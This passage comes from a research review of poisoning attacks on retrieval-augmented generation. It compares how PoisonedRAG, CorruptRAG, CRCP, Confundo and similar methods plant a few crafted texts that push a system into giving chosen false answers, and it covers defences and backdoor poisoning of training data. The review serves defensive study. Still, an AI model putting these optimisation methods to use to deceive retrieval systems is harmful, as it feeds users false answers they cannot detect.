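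One defence is to cap the length of the passage vectors. With a suitable cap on Contriever, Zhong and colleagues cut the retrieval rate of their planted texts from 99.4 to 0.6 per cent, while top-20 accuracy on the clean corpus fell from 56.7 to 53.4 per cent. Switching to cosine similarity cut the rate to zero but lowered accuracy to 49.8 per cent. They do not report optimising new texts against the capped scores, so these results may overstate the defence's effectiveness. Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted their attack to a similar defence, a filter on Contriever-ms that removes unusually long vectors. By penalising length during the search, they got texts past the filter and into the top ten for 9.6 per cent of questions on a topic, compared with about zero for earlier attacks.

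Retrievers that use cosine similarity from the start are also vulnerable. On one of them, E5, ten optimised advertisements for an invented phone reached the top ten for 76 per cent of unseen questions about buying a phone, while ten copies of the plain advertisement never did. E5 gives high similarity even to random pairs of texts, which means that its embeddings are concentrated in a narrow part of the space. A text in the middle of that region is close to many questions. MiniLM spreads its embeddings more evenly and was consistently harder to attack. CLIP-L was similarly vulnerable to universal page images because its question embeddings formed a single cluster. Ben-Tov and Sharif found this pattern in a small number of models and leave open whether the concentration of embeddings causes the vulnerability.

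### What carries over from evasion

Like evasion, these attacks use the gradient of a fixed model to choose changes to its input. They also have a precedent in universal attacks on classifiers, where one phrase causes an error when placed in front of any input. In retrieval, the attacker can affect everyone who asks a suitable question by planting the text once, without altering users' questions.

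The concept of transferability between models carries over much less well, because attacks crafted on a substitute model, a common approach against classifiers, rarely work on retrievers. Texts that Zhong and colleagues optimised for one retriever reached the top 20 on a closely related one, such as Contriever-ms, for less than 0.5 per cent of questions, and never did so on a different family of models. Li and colleagues tested transfer among seven retrievers and mostly found success rates of 0.0 per cent.

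Qian (2026) reports a very different figure in *SilentRetrieval*, where texts optimised on one retriever reached the top ten on unseen retrievers, including commercial ones, for an average of 65 per cent of questions. But Qian makes a separate text for each known question, starting from the passage that already ranks first for it. The edits are only meant to keep that passage retrievable after the attacker has inserted a false claim. Any competent retriever would rank such a text highly, so the result is probably due to the relevance of the original passage rather than to the transfer of optimised tokens.

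*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't need access to the embedding model's parameters, only the embeddings that a commercial service returns. It computes the centre of the embeddings of a group of questions, then reconstructs a text from that vector.

### A text with no original

The perturbation bound does not carry over to planted texts. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that adversarial machine learning has stopped making progress on language models, explains why the bound made sense for images. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the classifier ought to change its answer. Allowing only small changes to the pixels was a rough way to keep the right answer the same. Resisting small changes was necessary for security, though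 never sufficient, and it gave researchers a common scale for comparing attacks and defences.

Rando and colleagues draw their main contrast with jailbreaks. A language model should not produce harmful instructions whatever the prompt, so correct behaviour no longer depends on a particular input, and the attacker's prompt has no reference input to stay close to. Researchers therefore allow any prompt, and sometimes let the attacker retrain the model as well. Rando and colleagues conclude that attacks have become harder to compare and that defences have lost the formal basis they need for proofs. They also list the lack of a bound as a problem for poisoning and prompt injection.

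Retrieval seems to me to lie between the two cases, so the argument applies only in part.

Like a jailbreak prompt, a planted passage has no original. The passage that HotFlip starts from hardly counts as one, since the search may replace every token. Retrieval can still be right or wrong, because a retriever should return passages relevant to the question. Ranking gibberish in the top 20 for thousands of questions is plainly an error, but returning a well-written false statement about when a bridge opened is correct retrieval if the question is about that subject. The more an attacker has to write like an honest contributor, the less the attack depends on retriever error.

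The number of planted texts, their length or their fluency could take the place of the bound $\varepsilon$. The number is easy to state, but it means little without the retriever and the range of questions. One text reached 84 per cent of questions on Contriever and none on DPR. Similarly, Tran and colleagues note that the reach of UniC-RAG, a later attack that shares a few texts among many questions, depends on how well the attacker's sample of questions matches what people ask. Even a small number of planted texts can also contain any falsehood, whereas a small $\varepsilon$ kept the picture's meaning intact.

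Passage length is a weaker candidate for a limit on the attacker. When Zhong and colleagues planted 50 texts against Contriever-ms, texts of 20 tokens reached the top 20 for 82 per cent of questions, slightly more often than texts of 50 or 100 tokens. Texts of 10 tokens did so for 64 per cent. Clean passages in that corpus average 79 words, so a limit short enough to hinder the attacker would exclude most legitimate passages. Length mattered more for ColBERT, which, like ColPali, keeps one vector per token. Lengthening the texts from 50 to 250 tokens raised the rate from 12 to 20 per cent.

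Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Qian capped perplexity, and the planted texts averaged 32.4, against 28.4 for clean passages. They reached the top ten for 85 per cent of questions in a corpus of 361,000 passages, and the generator endorsed the false answer for 58 per cent. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that fluent versions of their texts kept most of their success on a chosen topic. Neither study tested fluent texts on a broad mix of questions, where the need for readable prose might constrain the attacker more. But most false statements read like ordinary writing, so measuring fluency would not identify them.

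### Adding keyword search

Gradient attacks exploit embeddings, so an operator can make them harder by also scoring passages another way. BM25, a standard keyword method, rewards a passage for containing the question's words, especially rare ones. None of the texts that Zhong and colleagues optimised for Contriever reached BM25's top 20. When they optimised texts against BM25 itself, the search produced one common question word repeated many times, which also failed. A text meant for many questions can match only the words they share, and BM25 gives those words little weight.

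Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tests a hybrid of the two methods:

$$\mathrm{score}(q, d) = \alpha \, \hat{v}(q, d) + (1 - \alpha) \, \hat{b}(q, d)$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the embedding score and $\hat{b}$ is the BM25 score, both rescaled from 0 to 1 for each question. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a planted text that has the best embedding score but matches no keywords gets a combined score of 0.5. A clean passage with 0.6 on embeddings and 1 on keywords gets 0.8, so it ranks higher.

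Thornton ran 50 attacks on a corpus of 67,941 posts about computer security. Each attack planted a pair of documents aimed at one question and succeeded if both reached the top five. The attacks succeeded 38 per cent of the time against embedding search alone, but never against hybrid search at any of the three values of $\alpha$. Adding keywords to the planted documents did not help the attacker, but optimising them for both scores raised the success rate to between 20 and 44 per cent. This last test used 25 trials on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where planted texts face less competition, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 38 per cent.

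The defence also failed on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, where both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without keyword search. Thornton reports zero overall success there because an attack counts as an overall success only if the planted documents also stay out of the results for harmless questions, and these did not. That would make the attack easier to notice, but anyone who asked the targeted question would still have received both documents. Keyword search is also unlikely to stop a plain false statement on the right subject. A text that gives the wrong opening year for the bridge will contain the words "bridge" and "opened", and would score well on both measures.

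## PoisonedRAG: a false answer from five planted texts

Zhong and colleagues' optimised texts reached the top 20 for thousands of questions, but most were gibberish and gave the generator no false answer to repeat. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) set out to control the answer. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants a few readable texts so that the system gives that answer to anyone who asks the question.

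### Threat model and objective

The attacker chooses a set of questions and a false answer for each, and can add a fixed number of texts per question to the corpus. The attacker can't read the corpus, query the generator or see its parameters. In the black-box version, the attacker can't query the retriever or see its parameters either, but in the white-box version the attacker can see the retriever's parameters. The attacker tries to maximise the attack success rate, which is the corpus-poisoning objective given earlier, averaged over the chosen questions.

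The attacker needs to know what people will ask, but not the exact wording. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question five times and left the planted texts unchanged. The rewording lowered the attack's success rate only from 97 to 87 per cent on one corpus.

### Two conditions that can conflict

The attacker can't solve this problem directly, because both the corpus and the generator are hidden. Zou and colleagues instead derive two conditions for each planted text $p$, one from the retriever $R$ and one from the generator $G$:

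$$p \in R(q; D \cup D_{\mathrm{poi}}), \qquad G(q, \{p\}) = a^*$$

The first, the retrieval condition, applies the formal definition of corpus poisoning to a single text. The second, the generation condition, requires only that the generator give the false answer when $p$ is the sole passage. This is a simplification, made because the attacker doesn't know which other passages the generator will receive. The attacker also can't query the real generator, so they check this condition with another language model.

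Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. At least one planted text must be retrieved, but the generation condition is closer to a rule of thumb. A generator that repeats a false claim when given a single passage may still answer correctly when it also sees a true one. Conversely, two planted texts that each fail alone might succeed together.

The conditions can conflict because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. In the bridge example, a text that only repeated the question would have the embedding $(1, 0)$ and a score of 1.00, more than the 0.96 of the planted text that gives the year as 1948. The retriever would rank it first, but it would contain no year for the generator to use. A convincing false passage usually includes names and circumstances that move its embedding away from the question. Optimising the whole passage with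 gradients can raise its score through word swaps that destroy the sentence stating the false answer.

Zou and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving each planted text two parts. A language model writes the part that makes the false claim. The other part resembles the question, which makes the whole text more similar to the question without interfering with the claim. Only the white-box version of the attack uses gradients to tune this second part.

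### Results on three corpora

The experiments used 100 closed questions (those with a specific factual answer) from each of three collections. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches and comes with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several texts, and the collection includes 5.2 million passages. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages from the web. By default, the retriever was Contriever and the generator was Google's PaLM 2. For each question, the system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five texts. Without an attack, the system answered 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

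The black-box attack succeeded for 97 per cent of the questions on Natural Questions, 99 per cent on HotpotQA and 91 per cent on MS MARCO. Across eight generators, the rates ranged from 88 to 99 per cent. White-box access to the retriever made little difference; the rates for PaLM 2 were 97, 94 and 90 per cent. Zou and colleagues suspect that the gradient search sometimes slightly damaged the meaning of the texts.

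The attack also worked against retrievers without Contriever's unusual weakness. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time with Contriever-ms and 95 per cent with ANCE, both of which had resisted universal texts much better. Corpus size mattered little, as the rate was still 95 per cent for the same questions on a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages. The planted texts reached the top five for only 0.3 per cent of 1,000 other questions and changed none of their answers.

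In these results, almost all the text given to the generator was planted. The attacker planted as many texts as the system retrieved, and on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages, but with 50 passages, of which at most five were planted, the black-box attack still succeeded for 41 per cent of HotpotQA questions.

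### Texts that meet only one condition

Zou and colleagues also planted texts that met only one of the conditions. The table's second column gives the average number of planted texts among the five passages retrieved on Natural Questions. The other columns give attack success rates.

| Planted texts | Retrieved, out of 5 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 5.0 | 3% | 6% | 2% |
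| Zhong and colleagues' optimised texts | 5.0 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Strings optimised only for the generator | 0.0 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| False claims, not tuned for retrieval | 2.4 | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Full attack, black-box | 4.8 | 97% | 99% | 91% |

On Natural Questions, the planted texts in the first two rows filled practically every place in the top five, but the system gave the attacker's answer for only 1 to 3 per cent of questions. An operator who counted retrieved planted texts, the measure used in the formal definition of corpus poisoning, would call both attacks almost perfect. In the third row, the attacker optimised strings to produce the answer, but the retriever never returned them.

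Plain false claims did much better, because a passage that answers a question is usually similar to it. On HotpotQA they succeeded every time, slightly more often than the full attack, and filled nearly all of the top five places. Tuning for retrieval helped only on the other two corpora, where the claims alone filled about two of the five places. The work needed to meet the retrieval condition therefore depends on the corpus. If few clean passages closely match the question, an attacker may need only a clearly written false claim.

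### Counting poison in a corpus and in training data

Five texts among 2.7 million are less than 0.0002 per cent of the corpus. Training-time poisoning can succeed with a similarly small share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch on data with planted backdoors. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

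The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with model size. Davies and Gal (2025) note in their summary that as few as 250 documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much data. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the poisoned share as 0.00016 per cent. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

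Earlier studies of this kind of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker would need 6 million poisoned tokens for the smallest training set and 260 million for the largest. Anthropic calls this assumption unrealistic because experiments on large models would then include more poisoned data than is ever likely to exist.

A count is also the better measure for corpus poisoning, but for a different reason. Clean passages that rank below the top-$k$ can't dilute the poison, as the bridge example showed. In training, every clean document affects the parameters, so dilution is possible in principle, and only experiments could show how much occurs.

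A plausible reason for the near-constant count is that a backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean documents, so adding more of them would rarely teach the model a different response to the trigger. If so, the finding might not extend to a false belief about a common subject, which additional clean documents would contradict.

The two counts also differ in scope. The 250 documents create a behaviour that any prompt containing the trigger can set off, whereas PoisonedRAG needs five texts for each question. An attacker would have to plant 5,000 texts to change the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions.

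A poisoned database is also easier to repair than a backdoored model. The operator only has to delete the planted texts, as in the bridge example, while the model's developer has to retrain it without the 250 documents or train it further to try to suppress the backdoor. The developer also can't easily test the repair without knowing the trigger.

Deletion requires someone to notice the false answer and trace it to its source. Zou and colleagues consider manual checks of the retrieved passages impractical, because wrong answers have many other causes. If the deleted texts came from a public web page that the attacker edited, they may return the next time the operator imports the page.

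### One planted text instead of five

Five texts per question may be more than a real attacker can plant unnoticed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 clean searches from Natural Questions and found that most returned fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer in the top five. Five planted texts therefore easily outnumber the correct evidence. The paper's attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one text per question.

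The text in CorruptRAG states the false answer and is also meant to discredit the correct one. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG doesn't require. In the first variant, CorruptRAG-AS, the text follows a fixed pattern. In the second, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites it as ordinary prose, which is meant to affect related questions too.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared these attacks with a PoisonedRAG attack that was also limited to one planted text. The table gives their results for 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. For the last column, they added five correct texts per question to the corpus and had the system retrieve ten passages instead of five.

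| Attack with one planted text | Planted text retrieved | Attack success rate | Success rate with five correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 99% | 69% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 98% | 95% | 81% |

The retriever returned all three kinds of text almost every time, so the difference in the third column comes from the generation condition. Dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate gives about 70 per cent for PoisonedRAG and 97 to 99 per cent for CorruptRAG. When the retrieved passages contradict one another, a text written in anticipation of the contradiction is much more effective than one that only states a falsehood.

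Zhang, Chen and colleagues found evidence that CorruptRAG is not prompt injection, although this feature makes the two look a little alike. They told the generator to ignore any instructions that came after the system's own. The success rate of an attack that used an overt instruction fell from 78 to 63 per cent, while both versions of CorruptRAG stayed above 90 per cent.

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) also plant a single document and extend the attack to questions whose answers depend on several linked facts.

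### More correct texts in the corpus

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea on a larger scale. Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench, covers 13 attacks and 7 defences on five sets of questions. For targeted attacks like these, it uses 100 questions from each set, chosen because the system did not give the attacker's answer before the attack. The system retrieved five passages using Contriever with cosine similarity and answered with GPT-4o-mini.

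For each set, the researchers also built two larger corpora, one with 5 additional correct texts per targeted question and one with 30. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, and the researchers placed the question in front of each to raise its similarity score. This gave the correct texts much the same advantage in retrieval as the planted ones.

The table gives the attack success rates on Natural Questions, with the average number of planted texts among the five retrieved passages in brackets. These averages are based on the assumption of five planted texts per question, the only number consistent with the perfect retrieval scores on HotpotQA. CorruptRAG therefore seems to have been tested with five texts per question instead of the one in its original design.

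| Correct texts added per question | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% (4.8) | 89% (4.3) | 88% (4.8) |
| 5 | 11% (2.4) | 14% (0.4) | 50% (2.0) |
| 30 | 3% (1.0) | 0% (0.0) | 20% (0.9) |

Adding correct texts hinders the attack in two ways, by pushing planted texts out of the top five and by contradicting those that remain. CorruptRAG-AS failed mainly for the first reason, since hardly any of its texts reached the generator once five correct texts were added. In the earlier test with ten retrieved passages, a single text of the same kind still succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also report that both versions of CorruptRAG became more effective on this corpus when the system retrieved more passages. Retrieving more passages can therefore help an attacker whose text would otherwise rank slightly too low to be retrieved.

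For PoisonedRAG, contradiction mattered more. With five correct texts added, its planted texts still held about half the places in the top five, but the attack succeeded for only 11 per cent of questions. CorruptRAG-AK's texts held slightly fewer places, but that attack succeeded for 50 per cent.

The decline was similar on the other question sets, though its size varied. On MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG fell from 81 to 30 and then 8 per cent, and CorruptRAG-AK from 96 to 66 and then 44 per cent. The CorruptRAG paper and the benchmark share a first author, so an independent test of CorruptRAG's advantage would be useful.

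### Why 97 per cent became 62

Even before Zhang, Xin and colleagues added any correct texts, PoisonedRAG succeeded for only 62 per cent of Natural Questions in their benchmark, compared with 97 per cent in the original study. They ran the original code, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the difference.

The largest identifiable cause is the model that wrote the false claims. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4, while the benchmark used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to write a claim that passed the attacker's own check. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues had GPT-4 write the claims and kept GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the success rate rose from 62 to 79 per cent.

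Some of the remaining gap may come from the generator. The original study used PaLM 2 by default, and that model is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the exact test. But the generator can't explain all of the gap, because the benchmark measured 80 per cent with GPT-4 both writing the claims and answering the questions, while Zou and colleagues reported 97 per cent for the same pairing.

The two studies also used different measures of success. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in its text. This can count failures as successes. If the attacker wants the answer "no", for example, the reply "I do not know" counts because it contains those letters. When people checked the answers from GPT-4, the success rate fell from 97 to 92 per cent. String matching can also miss successes. In a test on MS MARCO, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured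 a success rate for PoisonedRAG of 58 per cent by string matching, 69 per cent with a language model as judge and 73 per cent by human evaluation.

The questions also differed. The benchmark excluded questions for which the clean system already gave the attacker's answer, while Zou and colleagues only checked that the attacker's answer was wrong. The clean system answered 82 per cent of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 70 per cent in the original study, and questions that a system gets wrong are probably easier to attack. The similarity measure is a less likely cause, since the original attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with cosine similarity.

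In the CorruptRAG paper, one PoisonedRAG text succeeded 69 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, more often than five such texts did against the same generator in the benchmark. Comparisons between studies are therefore poor evidence of how much each additional planted text helps.

### A budget that fits retrieval

Let $m$ be the number of texts planted for a question, $p$ the number of passages in the top-$k$ that support the attacker's answer, and $c$ the number that support the correct one. If only planted texts support the false answer and no passage supports both answers, then

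$$p \le \min(m, k), \qquad p + c \le k$$

The poison budget $m$ limits $p$, but the answer depends on both $p$ and $c$. In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, $p$ averaged 4.8 out of 5, which left almost no room for correct evidence.

Two of the results above show why $p$ alone is not enough. The false claims that Zou and colleagues had not tuned for retrieval took 2.4 of the five places on average and succeeded 69 per cent of the time. In the benchmark, with five correct texts added, planted texts also took 2.4 places but succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. The generators and questions differed, and the average of 2.4 may combine questions with five planted passages and questions with none. But those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the benchmark's rate was 62 per cent before the researchers added correct texts. The more likely explanation is that most of the other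 passages retrieved in the benchmark supported the correct answer, whereas an ordinary Natural Questions search returns few that do.

A useful statement of the budget would therefore give $m$, $k$ and the number of correct passages the system retrieves without an attack. Only passage A gives the bridge's opening year, so two planted texts in the top five would already outnumber the correct evidence. A fact that dozens of passages repeat is a harder target, because the attacker first has to displace some of them. Chunking and reranking can change both $p$ and $c$, so the same $m$ may have different effects in different systems.

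Even $p$ and $c$ do not determine the answer, because a generator doesn't simply count passages. In one test, a single CorruptRAG text usually produced the attacker's answer even though five correct texts were available to the retriever. $p$ and $c$ would set a strict limit only if the system gave each passage one vote, as defences based on majority voting try to do.

Adding correct texts is also harder in practice than in these experiments, because the researchers knew the attacker's chosen questions and the right answers, while an operator knows neither in advance. The attacker can also respond by planting more texts. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve many more passages, the attack's success rate rose again as they planted more texts. Redundancy mainly protects facts that many sources already record, so an attacker who can plant only a few texts would do better to target a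 fact that appears in only one or two passages.

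## Planted texts in a pipeline that chunks and reranks

PoisonedRAG's attacker writes a few short texts and relies on the system to store and retrieve them whole. Many systems in use cut documents into chunks before indexing them and rerank what they retrieve, and either step could make the attack fail. Researchers attacking image classifiers had a similar problem about ten years ago, when attacks that worked on a digital file failed on a photograph of the printed image.

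### Adversarial images in front of a camera

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images and photographed the prints with a phone pointed roughly straight at the page. One test used only images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence in digital form, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 out of 255. Printing and photographing the images undid 5 per cent of the attacks made in a single coarse step, but 88 per cent of those refined over many small steps. The refined attacks probably relied on faint patterns that the printer and camera destroyed.

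Distance made the attack harder still. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed altered stop signs from 1.5 metres, and a detector recognised 82 to 93 per cent of the signs it had missed in digital form. They thought that if no one could make an image that fooled a model under most viewing conditions, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical impact.

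The answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the camera into the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $T$ is a distribution of transformations, such as rotations and changes of lighting, and $t(x')$ is the image that the classifier receives after one of them. The first term rewards the attacker's class $y^*$ on average over the transformations, and the second penalises visible differences from the original $x$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At each step the attacker samples new transformations and averages the gradients computed through them.

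Across 1,000 images, the classifier chose the attacker's class under an average of 96 per cent of random transformations. Athalye and colleagues also printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many angles. Withstanding a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image.

### Chunking as a transformation

A chunking rule also transforms the attacker's input before the model receives it, and the attacker usually doesn't know the rule. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, a preprint from June 2026, write the attacker's problem in almost the same form:

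$$\max_{D_{\mathrm{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\,A(q, \phi(D_{\mathrm{adv}}))\,\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the planted document, $\Phi$ a set of plausible chunking rules and $A$ a measure of how well the attack works on question $q$. The distance penalty has gone, since a planted text has no original.

Taking the expectation over chunking rules only makes up for the attacker's ignorance of the rule in use, because an operator usually picks one chunk size and keeps it, whereas a camera's view changes with every photograph. With text, a single effective chunk may also be enough, so an attacker can repeat the false claim throughout a document. This makes the document longer but doesn't require distorting any one passage.

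In the bridge example, an attack can fail if the attacker ignores chunking. Suppose the planted document begins with a sentence that resembles the question, gives the false year at the end, and scores 0.96 as a whole. A chunk boundary falls between the two parts, and the first chunk scores 0.90 and the second 0.50. The system now retrieves the first chunk and passage A (0.80), so the generator receives only the correct opening year, 1931.

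To measure this kind of damage, Nie and colleagues define the signal retention rate, the score of the best chunk divided by the score of the whole document:

$$\mathrm{SRR}(\phi, D_{\mathrm{adv}}, q) = \frac{\max_{c \in \phi(D_{\mathrm{adv}})} s(q, c)}{s(q, D_{\mathrm{adv}})}$$

In the bridge example, the rate is 0.90 / 0.96, or 0.94, even though the attack failed. This is because the measure covers only the retrieval condition, not whether the best chunk still contains the false answer.

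### From 88 to 13 per cent

Nie and colleagues tested four attacks, first on a system with only a retriever and a generator, then on one that also chunked documents and reranked the results. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator. The RAG Paradox is another black-box attack, and Joint-GCG uses gradients to optimise a text for the retriever and the generator together. CRCP is Nie and colleagues' own attack.

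| Attack | Retriever and generator only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

The pattern was the same on HotpotQA and MS MARCO and with five other generators. In the full pipeline, PoisonedRAG never exceeded 17 per cent and CRCP never fell below 88 per cent.

CRCP jointly optimises a planted text for its similarity to the question under many chunkings, its score from a substitute reranker, the "coherence" of each chunk, and the stability of its score when a chunk boundary moves. Nie and colleagues then removed parts of this objective.

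| Version of CRCP | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full objective | 92% |
| Without the boundary term | 61% |
| Without the reranker term | 56% |
| Without the coherence term | 43% |
| Retrieval term alone | 14% |

With the retrieval term alone, CRCP does about as badly as PoisonedRAG, which supports the view that similarity to the question isn't enough to get a text through the whole pipeline. It is less clear which of the other terms matters most. Nie and colleagues write that removing the reranker term weakens the attack most, but in their own results removing the coherence term weakens it more. Despite its name, the coherence term measures how similar each word of a chunk is to the question, not how coherent the chunk is. The reranker term's effect is also puzzling, because in a separate test, cutting it to a quarter of its usual weight lowered the success rate to 45 per cent, further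 than removing it altogether.

### Short texts and long chunks

The fall from 88 to 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with how short PoisonedRAG's texts are. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another study of practical pipelines, prints an example that is 29 words long, or about 170 characters. Even with a 50-character question in front, it would fit into a single chunk of 256 or 512 characters. The best chunk would then be the whole document, so the signal retention rate would be exactly 1.

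Nie and colleagues report much lower rates. PoisonedRAG's median was 0.32 with chunks of 128 characters, and their figures imply about 0.7 with chunks of 512. CRCP's medians at the same two sizes were 0.81 and 0.95. The PoisonedRAG documents they tested must therefore have been much longer than the original attack's texts, but the study does not give their length.

It also does not state the chunk size behind the 13 per cent. The size was probably 512 characters, because CRCP's 92 per cent in the same comparison matches its separate results for chunks of that size (89 to 94 per cent) and is well above those for 128-character chunks (70 to 85 per cent). Chunks of 512 characters would leave an original PoisonedRAG text intact, so the reranker would have to cause nearly all of the fall. That would be surprising, since rerankers give higher scores to passages that answer the question directly,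 as PoisonedRAG's texts are written to do.

The 88 per cent figure is also somewhat doubtful. In that test, 33 per cent of the responses contained the correct answer and 88 per cent contained the attacker's, so at least a fifth contained both. Some of those may have mentioned the attacker's answer without endorsing it.

CRCP's result depends on the substitute reranker. The attacker optimises against open models from the same architecture family as the victim's or, failing that, against a reranker trained on MS MARCO. Nie and colleagues justify the second option by claiming that attacks transfer well between rerankers, but they cite only the ablation above, which doesn't test transfer. The claim needs to be tested directly, because optimised texts rarely transferred between retrievers. No one seems to have independently replicated the study yet.

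### Confundo

Hu, Jiang and colleagues had made much the same complaint in February 2026. In their threat model, the attacker hides a short planted text inside a longer, harmless document, so a chunk boundary can fall anywhere in it. They fine-tuned a small language model to write such texts and rewarded it when substitute retrievers ranked a text highly and a substitute generator repeated its false answer. To prepare for chunking, they cut each text at a random point into a first part $p_1$ and a second part $p_2$ and used the reward

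$$\max\big(R(p_1), R(p_2)\big)$$

The model could therefore earn a high reward if either part worked alone. This is still optimisation over random transformations, but it exploits the fact that one surviving fragment can be enough.

The target system used chunks of 128 tokens (roughly 500 characters, close to the largest size in Nie and colleagues' study) and gave the generator three passages. With Llama3-8b as the generator and one planted text of about 30 words per question, Confundo succeeded for 88 per cent of questions about the Harry Potter novels. The next best attack, AuthChain from *One Shot Dominance*, reached 54 per cent. When Hu, Jiang and colleagues left the preparation for the pipeline out of the training, the system still retrieved the planted text 91 per cent of the time, but the success rate fell to 59 per cent. As in the bridge example, a fragment can be similar enough to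 the question for retrieval and still fail to convey the false answer.

No chunk size hindered every attack. Larger chunks helped some of the older attacks, because they left the planted text whole, but slightly weakened Confundo, because they surrounded its short text with more harmless material.

The two studies disagree about reranking. Hu, Jiang and colleagues found that it had limited impact. With a reranker, Confundo still succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and AuthChain's rate was practically unchanged at 55 per cent. The most likely reason is that the two studies used reranking differently. Nie and colleagues' reranker chose a few passages from a longer list and discarded the rest. Hu, Jiang and colleagues explain their result by saying that the order of the passages hardly affects the answer, which suggests that their reranker mainly reordered passages that the generator would receive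 anyway.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues also tried the attack on a long web page, a homepage they built for an invented person. They hid planted texts in its source code, where visitors wouldn't see them. Of 40 questions that a RAG system had answered correctly from the original page, it could answer only 2 from the altered one. They present this as a way for site owners to deter unauthorised scraping. It also shows that planted texts can survive the processing of a long document, though other sources were unlikely to contradict them because the person was invented.

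Both research groups measured the weakness of earlier attacks while promoting a new one, so they had an incentive to find a large gap. Their agreement makes it likely that success rates from simplified systems don't carry over to practical ones, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### The same text and eight generators

A planted text that gets through chunking and reranking still has to change the generator's answer. *DenialRAG*, from August 2026, compares five attacks on eight generators, including the 2026 models GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The experiments include no chunking or reranking. Each attack plants one document, and Contriever retrieves five passages. The new attack, also called DenialRAG, names the correct answer and gives a reason for rejecting it. The table shows attack success rates on 100 questions from Natural Questions that the system had answered correctly without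 a planted text. The last column is for a text that works more like a direct instruction to the generator.

| Generator | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 87% | 77% | 89% | 50% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% | 83% | 66% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 73% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 65% | 83% | 79% | 84% |
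| GPT-4o | 33% | 51% | 44% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 60% | 82% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 38% | 76% | 44% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 48% | 60% | 60% | 34% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all five attacks on all three question sets. GPT-5.5 resisted DenialRAG better than either, but CorruptRAG-AK succeeded against it on 76 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions and 91 per cent of those from HotpotQA.

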